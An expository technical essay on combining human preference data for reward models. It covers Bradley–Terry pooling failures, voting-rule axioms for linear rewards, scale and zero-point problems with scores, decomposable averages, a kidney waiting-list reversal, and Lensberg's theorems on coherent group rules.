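But win rates are a poor guide when opponents differ. In Dataset 1, nearly all of c's wins came against b, while a was compared only with c and won more than half the time. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for the strength of the opposition, which is why sports federations and model leaderboards use models of this kind. Because of this correction, the ranking no longer depends only on adding up wins. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024) notes that if people don't compare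 all the pairs, the Bradley–Terry and Borda rankings can differ even when choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

No ranking method removes the conflict altogether. Csató (2017), in *Some impossibilities of ranking in generalized tournaments*, proves that if players can meet any number of times, no method satisfies both self-consistency and a limited form of separability. This form of separability applies only when the same players have played the same number of matches in both tournaments. Self-consistency requires that players with equivalent results share a rank and that a player with an obviously better performance rank strictly higher, where beating a strong opponent counts for more than beating a weak one.

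Real comparisons are seldom spread evenly across pairs. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study platforms where users vote between the outputs of two anonymous models. Their theory assumes the same number of votes for every pair of models, but on Arena, the best-known platform, the number typically ranges from tens to hundreds. Reward-model data are even sparser, since people compare only a few of the possible answers to a prompt.

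When groups' comparisons are pooled, the number of times each pair is compared acts as a weight that nobody chose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when no set of scores matches the choices, Bradley–Terry training finds the scores with the smallest average mismatch, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If group A mostly compares answers about politics and group B mostly compares jokes, the pooled scores depend on what each group compared most often as well as on what it preferred. Weighting each group's total loss doesn't correct this.

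One remedy is to fit a separate model to each person before combining their preferences. Noothigattu and colleagues describe a food charity whose stakeholders each compared possible recipients of a donation. The researchers fitted a Thurstone–Mosteller model to each stakeholder's answers, used it to predict that person's full ranking, and combined the rankings by Borda count. Every stakeholder then contributes a complete ballot, however uneven the original comparisons were, and when two groups of stakeholders are merged, their points are added. This method requires enough comparisons from each person to fit a model, and a record of who made each one.

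### Scores computed from features

The Borda result also assumes that the fit can give each option any score. A reward model can't do this, because it computes every score from features that different answers share. The simplest case is a linear reward, $r(x) = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \dots$, where the $x_k$ are the features and training sets the weights $\theta_k$.

A linear Bradley–Terry reward can fail separability even with equal numbers of comparisons. Suppose four options have two features each: a = (1, 0), b = (1, 1), c = (0, 0) and d = (0, 4). Two datasets each contain 1,000 comparisons of every pair.

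| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| c against a | 550–450 | 550–450 | 1,100–900 |
| b against a, and b against c | 500–500 each | 818–182 each | 1,318–682 each |
| d against a, and d against c | 500–500 each | 998–2 each | 1,498–502 each |
| d against b | 500–500 | 989–11 | 1,489–511 |
| Fitted score of a, with c at 0 | −0.06 | −0.13 | 0.05 |

In both datasets, c beats a and has the same record as a against everyone else, yet the pooled fit ranks a above c. In the pool, d's advantage limits the weight of the second feature, which leaves b's score too low for its record. Raising the weight of the first feature corrects b's score but also raises a's, because a has that feature too. With four separate scores, the fit would have raised only b's.

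Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, examine what voting rules can achieve under this restriction. In their model, voters rank the options by their own linear rewards, and the rule must return a ranking that some linear reward could produce. They proved the result mentioned earlier, that a linear reward fitted with any of the usual convex losses, including Bradley–Terry's, can override a unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* later found an incorrect value in the proof, but the value can be corrected and the theorem holds. Noothigattu and colleagues had already shown that Bradley–Terry respects a unanimity condition of this kind when rewards are not restricted to be linear.

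Ge and colleagues therefore turn to other rules and ask, among other things, whether they are separable. This test is weaker than the one above, because it applies only when two electorates produce the same complete ranking. The combined electorate must then produce that ranking too. The test doesn't apply to the 2020 counterexample, where Dataset 1 gives the order a, c, b and Dataset 2 gives b, a, c.

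#### Copeland's rule

The Copeland rule ranks each option by how many others it beats in majority contests. Ge and colleagues adapt it to linear rewards. Their version fills the ranking from the top, giving each place to the highest-scoring option that a linear reward could put there, and never contradicts a unanimous preference. It also follows a consistent majority order whenever a linear reward can produce it. But like the original Copeland rule, it fails even the weak form of separability.

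In their example with seven options, a beats b on Copeland scores by 5 to 4 in one electorate and by 6 to 5 in another, but b beats a by 6 to 5 when the electorates are combined. Copeland scores ignore margins, so they don't show how close b was to winning in the first electorate. Among its five voters, b beats a by 4 votes to 1 and loses to two other options by only 3 to 2. The second electorate's votes overturn those narrow defeats but not b's large win over a.

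#### Kemeny's rule

The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, where a disagreement is one voter ordering one pair of options the other way. Linear Kemeny does the same but considers only rankings that a linear reward can produce. Disagreements add up across electorates, so a ranking that is best for each of two electorates is also best for both together. The rule therefore passes the weak test but not the pairwise one. On the counts from the 2020 counterexample, it puts a above c in each dataset but returns c, b, a for the pool, with 14 disagreements.

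Linear Kemeny can also override a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues construct an example with 20 options and seven features, in which ranking option 1 above option 2 requires $\theta_1 > \theta_2$. The other 18 options form six groups of three. Ranking the first group in its usual order requires $\theta_2 > \theta_3$, the next requires $\theta_3 > \theta_4$, and so on to the last, which requires $\theta_7 > \theta_1$. A linear reward can't satisfy all seven conditions, because they form a cycle. All six voters prefer option 1 to option 2, and each reverses a different group of three.

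Any linear reward must also break the circle somewhere. Reversing a group of three contradicts five of the six voters on three pairs, while reversing options 1 and 2 contradicts all six voters on just one pair. The rule therefore ranks option 2 above option 1, even though every voter prefers option 1.

Excluding any ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference is the obvious repair, but it destroys separability. Adding three voters is enough to show this. Two of them share the ranking R of one of the original six voters, and the third prefers option 2 to option 1. The table counts the disagreements with R and with the ranking that differs from R only by reversing options 1 and 2.

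| Voters | R (option 1 above option 2) | Option 2 above option 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The original six | 30 | 24 |
| The additional three | 4 | 8 |
| All nine | 34 | 32 |

The six voters all agree on option 1, so the repaired rule can't use the ranking with 24 disagreements and returns R (or one of the five rankings tied with it). The rule also returns R for the three additional voters. When all nine vote together, the preference for option 1 is no longer unanimous, so the restriction no longer applies. The rule then returns the ranking with 32 disagreements, which puts option 2 on top. The columns still add up, but the set of rankings the rule may choose from doesn't carry over from the separate groups to the combined one.

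Ge and colleagues find a rule that passes the weak test. It fills the ranking from the top as before, but in order of first-place votes. Its drawback is that it discards everything else the voters expressed.

### Richer rewards and better data

A linear reward is a very restricted model, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) show in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that more flexible models can still have these problems if their flexibility is fixed. For polynomial rewards of any fixed degree $d$, they construct $d(d+1) + 2$ options and two groups of voters, with two thirds and one third of the votes, that disagree about every pair except one. The fitted reward gets that pair wrong. For degree 10 the construction uses 112 options, far fewer than the number of answers a language model can give. They prove a similar result for small neural networks of any fixed width of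 at least two, within suitable limits on the size of the weights. These results concern unanimity, not separability, but the obstacle is the same as in the four-option example, where the model can't adjust one option's score without changing others.

Changing the data can make a fitted linear reward respect unanimity. Under suitable assumptions about the loss and the voters, it does so if the differences between the compared answers point in all directions equally often and all have the same length. The reward can still override a consistent majority order. The condition is a geometric analogue of comparing every pair equally often and works for a related reason, since common or long differences would otherwise have too much influence on the weights. A developer can't meet it exactly with real answers, but can get closer by choosing which comparisons to collect or by reweighting them.

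*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* changes the reward rather than the data. It adds a separate correction to each option's score and looks for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and, as far as cycles allow, majority preferences. New answers have no correction, so only the linear part of the reward can be used after training. A second version therefore also penalises the linear part for each comparison it gets wrong. On a dataset of real preferences, the resulting linear reward had 16% fewer violations of unanimity and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit.

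### What one score per answer can represent

Some of the misfit would remain even with unlimited features and perfectly even data. One set of scores can reproduce all the choice probabilities only if the gaps between scores add up to zero around every loop of options. In the pool from the 2020 counterexample, the required gaps from a to c, c to b and b to a are $\log 1.5$, $\log 100$ and $\log 100$, which add up to 9.6. Neither dataset contains a loop by itself, so separate scores can reproduce each one's choice probabilities exactly, with a combined loss of 24.7. Fitting one set of scores to both datasets raises the loss to 78.0.

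Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, separate this kind of misfit from the kind that comes from poor features. Let $\bar p$ be the true share of people who prefer one answer to another. Let $\tilde p$ be the average of such shares over all pairs of answers that look the same to the model, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ the share that the fitted scores predict. The loss in excess of the best possible prediction is then exactly

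$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big],$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. The term on the left is the embedding loss, which comes from features too coarse to tell some answers apart. The other term is the agreement cost, which comes from preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. Finer features reduce the embedding loss but can reveal more cycles and so raise the agreement cost.

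Their smallest example has three answers in a cycle, each beating the next with probability two thirds. If the features can't distinguish two of the answers, every averaged share is one half. Equal scores then predict these averages perfectly, and the whole excess, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. If the features distinguish all three, the embedding loss disappears, but the best scores are still equal, so the same 0.057 is now agreement cost.

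In this example the total doesn't change. Finer features can never raise it if training finds the best scores, because the model can still return the scores it would have given without them. Dong and colleagues report that in experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and chatbot comparisons, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as they added dimensions, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number. The first two findings match the theory, but the last must come from imperfect fitting or estimation rather than from the trade-off itself. For a developer who pools groups, the decomposition is more useful as a diagnosis. If most of the excess is agreement cost, a larger model won't help, because the groups' combined preferences don't fit on one scale.

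Pooling can also lose information even when the fit is perfect. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that if there are at least two types of user, no method can learn the ranking by average reward from comparisons that don't record who made them. Suppose 48% of people choose X over Y. This could be because everyone prefers Y by 0.07 points, or because 40% favour X by 3 points and 60% favour Y by 1.6. In the second case, X has the higher average reward, by 0.24 points. Both populations produce the same pooled data, so the fitted reward puts Y above X either way.

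## Scores without a common zero or scale

Zero votes means no support, so a party with 40,000 votes has twice the support of a party with 20,000. But a reward score of 4 isn't twice as good as a score of 2, because the zero point is arbitrary. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, distinguishes ratio scales, such as length, where people choose only the unit, from interval scales, such as temperature in degrees Celsius, where they also choose the zero. Votes, populations and money are on ratio scales, so it makes sense to divide things in proportion to them. Bradley–Terry scores have no true zero, so they can't serve as entitlements.

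### The zero point

Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 3, 1 and 0, and a developer wants to show each answer to users in proportion to its score. Adding the same constant to all three scores doesn't affect any predicted choice, but it changes how often users see each answer.

| Constant added | Scores | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3, 1, 0 | 75%, 25%, 0% |
| 1 | 4, 2, 1 | 57.1%, 28.6%, 14.3% |
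| 10 | 13, 11, 10 | 38.2%, 32.4%, 29.4% |

Statisticians choose the zero by convention. According to Fang and colleagues, they commonly make the scores add up to zero or give one chosen option a score of zero. Under the first convention, proportional division is impossible because the total to divide by is zero.

A reward model's scores are even less determined, because each comparison is between answers to the same prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt also leaves every predicted choice unchanged. If a poem scores 5 and an answer to a medical question scores 2, the comparisons provide no evidence that the poem is the better answer.

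Taking exponentials of the scores avoids the problem. Fang and colleagues call $e^r$ the strength of an option with score $r$. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by the same number, so the ratios between strengths stay the same. Dividing in proportion to strength therefore gives the three answers 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, whatever the constant. This division is also coherent across answers, because when one answer is withdrawn, the others keep their relative shares.

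In choice theory, this property is Luce's choice axiom, and it has a well-known drawback. Suppose half of all commuters drive and half take a red bus. If the city adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical, the axiom predicts that a third will choose each option, although nobody has a reason to stop driving.

Even when a dataset seems to supply a natural zero, removing an answer can shift the scores relative to it. Pukdee and colleagues show that if a dataset draws its winning and losing answers independently, an answer's score can be the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers, so an answer equally common in both scores zero. Suppose X makes up 60% of the winners and 20% of the losers, Y makes up 30% of each, and Z makes up the rest. The scores are 1.10 for X, 0 for Y and −1.61 for Z. If the developer removes Z and every comparison that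 involves it, X scores 0.51 and Y scores −0.59. The gap between X and Y is still 1.10, but Y has gone from neutral to negative even though people's judgments between X and Y haven't changed.

### The size of the gaps

The unit is less arbitrary than the zero, but the gaps between scores reflect noise in people's judgements as well as strength of preference. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry model from a more general one by setting the scale of this noise to 1. Scores are therefore in units of noise, and noisier judgements produce smaller gaps. For the simulated judges in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), doubling the noise has the same effect as halving every difference in quality, so a judge who labelled a pair correctly 90% of the time would do so only 75% of the time.

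The lack of a common scale matters when a developer fits separate scores to two groups and averages them. Suppose group D chooses X over Y 90% of the time, and group E chooses Y over X 75% of the time. The fitted score gaps are 2.20 in favour of X and 1.10 in favour of Y, so the average favours X by 0.55. But D's members may feel no more strongly than E's and just judge twice as consistently. Correcting for this halves D's gap to 1.10, and X and Y tie. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether D's members feel more strongly or judge more consistently.

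Some models estimate consistency separately. In one that *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) uses for comparison, the chance that annotator $u$ prefers option $i$ to option $j$ is

$$\sigma\big(\gamma_u (s_i - s_j)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $s_i$ and $s_j$ are scores that all annotators share, and $\gamma_u$ is the annotator's consistency. Doubling every $\gamma_u$ and halving every score gives the same predictions, so the unit becomes as arbitrary as the zero and has to be set by convention.

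The model gives consistent annotators more influence, which is sensible if everyone is trying to measure the same thing. But if groups have different values, the shared scores lean towards whichever group answers most predictably. Group D would gain influence over E for a reason unrelated to its size or the strength of its claim.

The loss function also affects the gaps. Some developers require a minimum gap, or margin, between the preferred answer and the rejected one, usually by subtracting the margin from the gap before computing the logistic loss. For a 75–25 split, a margin of 1 raises the best-fitting gap from 1.10 to 1.78. Scores from two reward models are therefore hard to compare unless both were trained with the same loss.

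Reinforcement learning depends on the scale of the scores but not on their zero. In the ideal solution given earlier, a constant added to all the scores for a prompt cancels out, but doubling the scores has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, which sets how strongly training favours high scores.

### Averages and regrouping

Scores without a true zero have no meaningful total to divide, but they can have a meaningful average. The counterpart of coherence for averages is that replacing each score in a subset with the subset's average must not change the overall average.

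Groups A, B and C, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, earlier wanted scores of 0, 10 and 20 for an answer. The weighted mean was 7, and it fell to 3.75 when C left. If A and B now both ask for 3.75 and C still asks for 20, the mean is

$$0.8 \cdot 3.75 + 0.2 \cdot 20 = 7.$$

Although C's departure changes the result, the score that A and B reach on their own is enough to combine them with C again. A developer could collect one average from each region and compute the overall result without seeing any individual scores.

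For $n$ equally weighted scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$, write $M_n$ for their average, and let $\bar{s}$ be the average of the first $k$ of them. The condition is then

$$M_n(\underbrace{\bar{s}, \dots, \bar{s}}_{k}, s_{k+1}, \dots, s_n) = M_n(s_1, \dots, s_n).$$

Marichal calls this decomposability. Kiss and Shulman (2026), in *N-ary quasi-arithmetic means and families without regularity*, call it the replacement axiom.

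An average that replaces $k$ scores has to appear $k$ times. The mean of 2, 4 and 9 is 5, but averaging 2 and 4 to get 3 and then averaging 3 with 9 gives 6. Marichal shows that no continuous, strictly increasing rule can ignore the number of scores behind each partial result and still return the common value when all the scores are equal. Each region must therefore report its size or weight along with its average.

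The median fails the test. The median of 0, 0, 9, 5 and 9 is 5. The first three scores have a median of 0, but replacing each of them with 0 gives 0, 0, 0, 5 and 9, which lowers the overall median to 0. The replacement changes only the first 9, which affects the overall median but not the median of the first three scores.

The method that shifts weight towards the worst-fitted group also fails in its limiting form, which picks the midpoint between the lowest and highest scores. It gave 10 for all three groups and 5 for A and B alone, but when 5 replaces the scores of A and B, the three scores are 5, 5 and 20, and the midpoint rises to 12.5. The minimum passes, because replacing some scores with their own minimum doesn't change the lowest score overall.

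### The Kolmogorov–Nagumo theorem

In 1930, Andrey Kolmogorov and Mitio Nagumo independently identified all the averages that pass the test and meet a few basic conditions. The average must be continuous, ignore the order of the scores, return the common value when all the scores are equal, and rise whenever any score rises. A family of averages satisfies these conditions and decomposability if and only if there is a continuous, strictly monotonic function $\varphi$ such that

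$$\varphi\big(M_n(s_1, \dots, s_n)\big) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varphi(s_i).$$

The rule converts each score with $\varphi$, takes the ordinary mean, and converts the result back. Taking $\varphi(x) = x$ gives the arithmetic mean, and $\varphi(x) = \log x$ gives the geometric mean. One fixed function applies to everyone, whoever else is present, as with the coherent rules for dividing money.

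We can find $\varphi$ by using averages to mark points between two scores $a$ and $b$. For any fraction $k/n$, let $f(k/n)$ be the average of $n$ scores, of which $k$ equal $b$ and the others equal $a$. Decomposability ensures that equal fractions give the same point. For example, $f(2/4)$ is the average of $a, b, a, b$. Replacing both scores in each pair with the pair's average gives four copies of $f(1/2)$, whose average is $f(1/2)$.

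Now take several marks on the ruler, written with the same denominator. Decomposability lets us replace each mark with the copies of $a$ and $b$ behind it without changing the average. All that matters is then the overall fraction of $b$s, so

$$M_n\big(f(t_1), \dots, f(t_n)\big) = f\left(\frac{t_1 + \dots + t_n}{n}\right).$$

The function $\varphi$ is the inverse of $f$, which turns a score into its position on the ruler.

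Continuity extends the result from the marks to all the scores in between. Kiss and Shulman prove that this assumption is unnecessary because the other conditions already prevent gaps between the marks. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) had shown that continuity is unnecessary when the average is homogeneous. However, requiring the average to rise with every score excludes some decomposable rules, such as the minimum, which doesn't change when only people other than the worst-off gain.

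### Matching the average to the scale

The theorem allows any $\varphi$, but the meaning of the scores narrows the choice. If they have a true zero and only the unit is arbitrary, the average should be homogeneous, so that doubling every score doubles the result. Pasteczka (2014), in *Scales of quasi-arithmetic means determined by invariance property*, proves that for positive scores this leaves only the power means,

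$$\left(\frac{x_1^p + \dots + x_n^p}{n}\right)^{1/p},$$

with the geometric mean taking the place of $p = 0$. If the zero is arbitrary but the unit is fixed, adding a constant to every score should add it to the average. That leaves the arithmetic mean and the exponential means,

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{e^{\beta x_1} + \dots + e^{\beta x_n}}{n}\right), \quad \beta \neq 0.$$

When both are arbitrary, only the arithmetic mean remains, a result that Marichal attributes to Nagumo.

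An unsuitable average can rank options differently depending on an arbitrary choice of measurement, such as where zero is set. Suppose two groups give option X scores of 1 and 9, and both give option Y a score of 4. The geometric mean is 3 for X and 4 for Y. If we add 10 to every score, the geometric mean is 14.46 for X and 14 for Y, so X moves ahead.

Exponential means have the opposite weakness, since rescaling all the scores can change the winner. If X has scores of 0 and 4 and Y has 1 and 1, the exponential mean with $\beta = -1$ is 0.68 for X and 1 for Y, so Y wins. Halving all the scores gives 0.57 for X and 0.50 for Y, so X wins. Doubling the noise in everyone's judgements would also halve the gaps between scores, so less careful labelling could change the winner even if nobody's preferences had changed.

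These results assume that all groups share a zero and unit. If the developer fits each group's scores separately, each group can have its own zero and unit. The table shows whether changing them can alter the order of the options.

| Average | One group adds a constant to all its scores | One group multiplies all its scores by a positive number |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | No effect on the order | Can change the order |
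| Geometric | Can change the order | No effect on the order |
| Exponential | Can change the order | Can change the order |

With an arithmetic mean, the groups' scores don't need a common zero, because adding a constant to all of one group's scores changes every option's average by the same amount and leaves the order unchanged. Different units are a problem, because doubling a group's scores has the same effect on the order as doubling its weight. A developer therefore needs some way to compare the groups' units before adding up their scores, and the groups' comparisons of options don't provide one.

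### A waiting list that changed order

Normalising scores against whoever else is in the pool can make the order of two claimants depend on a third. A Macmillan textbook chapter describes a well-known example, the American kidney allocation system of the late 1980s, roughly following an account by Peyton Young.

Patients received two points for each antigen they shared with the donor and one point for every ten percentage points of sensitisation, a measure of how many donors' kidneys their immune systems would probably reject. They also received up to ten points for waiting time, based on their rank. On a list of $n$ patients, the one who had waited $k$th longest got

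$$10 \cdot \frac{n - k + 1}{n}$$

points. The table shows the totals before and after Patient 5, who has the most points, receives a kidney and leaves.

| Patient | Months waited | Medical points | Total with five patients | Total with four patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6 | 8 + 6 = 14 | 7.5 + 6 = 13.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 5 + 0 = 5 |
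| 4 | 2 | 12 | 4 + 12 = 16 | 2.5 + 12 = 14.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 21 | 2 + 21 = 23 | – |

If two kidneys become available at once, they go to Patients 5 and 4. If the second becomes available slightly later, Patient 5 has already left the list, and the kidney goes to Patient 1 instead of Patient 4, even though neither of them has changed in any way that should matter.

This happens because Patient 5 had waited the shortest time. When the patient at the bottom of the waiting order leaves, the patient in position $k$ loses $10(k-1)/(n(n-1))$ points. Patient 1 loses nothing, while Patient 4 loses 1.5 points, which is more than Patient 4's one-point lead.

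Malaysia's MOSS system also used ranks. According to *From MOSS to MyKAS*, the patient who had waited longest got 20 points and the one who had waited the shortest time got none. If the patient with no points left, the next-lowest patient would therefore drop to zero.

A score based on rank doesn't always cause a reversal. *Allocation of Deceased Kidneys* (2013), a later version of the American policy, still gave points for rank, but never more than one. On a list of 75 people, the longest-waiting patient got 75/75 of a point and the next got 74/75. Patients also got a point for each full year of waiting, and the other awards with a stated size were whole numbers, such as four points for high sensitisation. Two patients' points for rank always differed by less than one, so rank could only break ties between patients with the same number of whole points. Unless doctors added fractional points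 for urgency, a patient leaving the list could change the others' totals but not their order.

A simpler rule bases each patient's points only on that patient's own record. At two points per month waited, Patient 4 would have 16 points and Patient 1 would have 15, whether or not Patient 5 was on the list. American policy later took this approach, counting days waited and dividing by 365.

### Group weights based on rank

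The same formula causes the same problem when it sets group weights. Suppose a developer ranks groups by how long they have taken part in a project and gives the $k$th of $n$ groups a weight of $(n - k + 1)/n$. Groups F, G and H joined in that order, so their weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. F prefers Y to X by 3 points, G prefers X to Y by 5, and H is indifferent. X's weighted advantage is

$$-3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot \tfrac{2}{3} + 0 \cdot \tfrac{1}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3},$$

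so the developer chooses X. If H leaves, the weights of F and G become 1 and 1/2. X's advantage is now

$$-3 \cdot 1 + 5 \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{2},$$

so the developer chooses Y. H had no preference between the two answers, but its presence decided the outcome by changing the ratio of F's weight to G's from 2:1 to 3:2.

A small change to the example makes the rule fail separability as well. If H prefers Y by half a point, the developer chooses Y for F and G together and also for H alone. But with all three groups, X's advantage is 1/3 − 1/6 = 1/6, so the developer chooses X, even though H would get Y by not taking part.

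Only departures from lower ranks cause this. If F leaves instead, the weights of G and H go from 2/3 and 1/3 to 1 and 1/2, but their ratio stays 2:1. Each group's weight is proportional to the number of groups ranked at or below it, so newcomers at the bottom gradually reduce the advantage of the groups at the top. Weighting each group by the number of months it has taken part, up to a fixed date, would avoid this.

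### Rescaling each group's scores

A developer can instead rescale each group's scores by its own range, so that its least preferred answer gets 0 and its favourite gets 1. A group's scores then don't depend on which other groups are present. If X and Y are the only answers, F's preference of 3 and G's preference of 5 both become 1, and the answers tie. H has a range of zero, so the developer has to treat it as a special case, for example by giving all its answers the same score. X and Y then tie with or without H.

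The disadvantage is that the result now depends on which answers are included. Suppose the developer adds an answer Z that neither group likes. The table shows two versions of Z, with each group's original scores in the order X, Y, Z.

| | F's scores | G's scores | Rescaled totals for X, Y, Z | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F strongly dislikes Z | 0, 3, −3 | 5, 0, 0 | 1.5, 1, 0 | X |
| G strongly dislikes Z | 0, 3, 0 | 5, 0, −5 | 1, 1.5, 0 | Y |

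Z comes last in both cases, but it determines whether X or Y wins. A very bad answer widens the score range of the group that dislikes it, which shrinks that group's preference between X and Y. A reward model can score any output, so the range depends on which answers the developer samples.

Rescaling also discards strength of preference. It removes the advantage of groups that judge more consistently, but it gives a nearly indifferent group as much influence as one with strong preferences. If a group chooses X over Y 51% of the time, rescaling widens the gap between the two scores from 0.04 to 1.

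Dividing all the groups' scores by a single number computed from the pool, such as the overall standard deviation, is safer for the arithmetic mean because it scales every gap by the same factor, but it isn't safe for an exponential mean. In the earlier example, halving the scores put X ahead of Y, so a group could change the winner just by joining if it doubled the overall spread.

Developers sometimes normalise reward scores for reasons unrelated to fairness between groups. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reward centring, which subtracts a running mean from the scores. This sets the zero but leaves the unit open, so D's gap is still 2.20 and E's is still 1.10. Subtracting one mean from all the scores also doesn't make different prompts comparable, since each prompt can still have its own constant. The guide also suggests reward models with separate scores for helpfulness,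 safety and accuracy. Combining those scores raises the same question of units as combining scores from different groups.

To put every group's scores on a common scale, a developer can choose two reference answers for each prompt in advance, such as a string of gibberish and a competent reply, and rescale each group's scores so that these get 0 and 1. Existing scores then stay the same when a group or an answer is added. The method works only if every group clearly prefers the same reference answer. If a group scores the two almost equally, rescaling greatly magnifies all its other preferences, and if it prefers the gibberish, rescaling reverses them. Using these reference answers is also a value judgement, because it treats the difference between gibberish and competence as equally important to every group.

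## Rules that combine the groups' utilities

A group that leaves can't take a piece of a shared model with it, but the others can agree to keep it at the utility it received. This gives a coherence test for shared outcomes. Suppose a developer has measured every group's utility on an accepted scale, so that each possible model corresponds to a list of numbers, one per group. When some groups leave, the reduced problem is to choose again among the outcomes that give the departed groups exactly the utility they had. The rule is coherent if the original outcome is still a valid choice for the remaining groups.

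The game theorist John Harsanyi used this idea in 1959, but only for pairs. He required that no two bargainers want to change the split between them while everyone else's payoff stays the same. Lensberg (1985), in *Stability, Collective Choice and Separable Welfare*, extended the condition to subsets of any size and noted that Balinski and Young had independently used a similar one for allocating legislative seats.

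### Why sums pass

Suppose a rule picks the outcome with the largest value of $f_1(u_1) + \dots + f_n(u_n)$, where $u_i$ is the utility of group $i$ and each $f_i$ is an increasing function that stays the same whoever is present. Let $u^*$ be the chosen outcome and $I$ the groups that stay. Let $u$ be any outcome that keeps the departed groups at their old utilities. Since $u^*$ has the largest total,

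$$\sum_{i \in I} f_i(u_i) + \sum_{j \notin I} f_j(u^*_j) \;\leq\; \sum_{i \in I} f_i(u^*_i) + \sum_{j \notin I} f_j(u^*_j).$$

The groups outside $I$ contribute the same amount to both sides, so subtracting it shows that $u^*$ is still the best outcome for the groups in $I$. If another outcome ties with $u^*$ in the reduced problem, it also ties in the full problem, so the rule satisfies the substitution clause too.

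The weighted sum of utilities is a rule of this kind, with $f_i(u_i) = w_i u_i$. The Nash product, which John Nash proposed for bargaining in 1950, multiplies the groups' utilities, each measured from what the group would get without an agreement. It is also a rule of this kind, because maximising a product of positive numbers is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms.

Other rules don't add the groups' utilities together. The worst-off rule maximises the lowest utility. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, gives every group the same fraction of the highest utility it could reach in any feasible outcome.

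Suppose the utilities of A and B can total at most 12, as can those of A and C, while B and C don't compete. The table shows the utilities each rule picks for all three groups with equal weights, and what it picks for A and B when C's utility is fixed at that first result.

| Rule | A, B and C | A and B choose again |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0, 12, 12 | 0, 12 |
| Nash product | 4, 8, 8 | 4, 8 |
| Worst-off rule | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
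| Leximin | 6, 6, 6 | 6, 6 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 8 |

Only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails here. When all three groups are included, each could reach 12, so they all get the same utility. When C's utility is fixed at 6, A can reach only 6 but B can still reach 12, so the rule gives B twice as much as A. Rescaling each group's scores by its own range had a similar weakness, because the range depended on which answers were included. As with shares of a model's answers, this kind of failure requires at least three groups.

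The worst-off rule passes in this example because only one outcome has a lowest utility of 6. In another example, from Lensberg, three groups can independently reach utilities of up to 1, 2 and 3. The worst-off rule accepts every outcome in which nobody gets less than 1, including (1, 1, 1). But if the group limited to 1 leaves, the rule requires at least 2 for each of the others, so it rejects (1, 1). Leximin avoids this failure by raising all the utilities together until some group can go no higher, then continuing with the rest. Here it moves from (1, 1, 1) to (1, 2, 2) and then to (1, 2, 3).

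### Lensberg's theorems

Leximin is coherent without maximising a sum, but it isn't continuous. Suppose one of two groups can reach a utility of 2, and the other can have 1 whatever the first gets. Leximin picks (2, 1). If giving the first group 2 lowers the other's utility by 0.01, leximin picks about (0.995, 0.995), which halves the first group's utility. This is a serious drawback when the utilities are estimated from noisy comparisons.

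Lensberg (1987) proved in *Stability and Collective Rationality* that continuity separates leximin from the rules that maximise a sum. If a rule is continuous, coherent for pairs and Pareto optimal, it maximises a sum of increasing functions, one for each group. A rule is Pareto optimal if no feasible outcome is better than its choice for some group and worse for none. Each group's function stays the same whichever other groups are present, like the fixed schedule in Young's (1987) theorem on claims.

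The theorem requires at least three potential groups and a rule that returns a single outcome for every problem. The feasible utilities must form a closed, bounded and convex set with no negative values and at least one outcome that gives everyone more than zero. The set must also allow free disposal, meaning any group's utility can fall while the others' stay the same. Since the plain sum can have several best outcomes, it satisfies the theorem only as a limiting case.

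The main idea of the proof is to look at the rate at which the rule trades one group's utility for another's. Write $m(u_A, u_B)$ for this rate between A and B at a given outcome. By coherence it doesn't depend on C's utility, so the rates between pairs must fit together:

$$m(u_A, u_B) = m(u_A, u_C)\, m(u_C, u_B).$$

If we fix $u_C$ at any convenient number, the right-hand side becomes a product of a factor that depends only on $u_A$ and a factor that depends only on $u_B$. Integrating the first factor gives $f_A$, and integrating the reciprocal of the second gives $f_B$. The theorem requires a third group because this step uses one.

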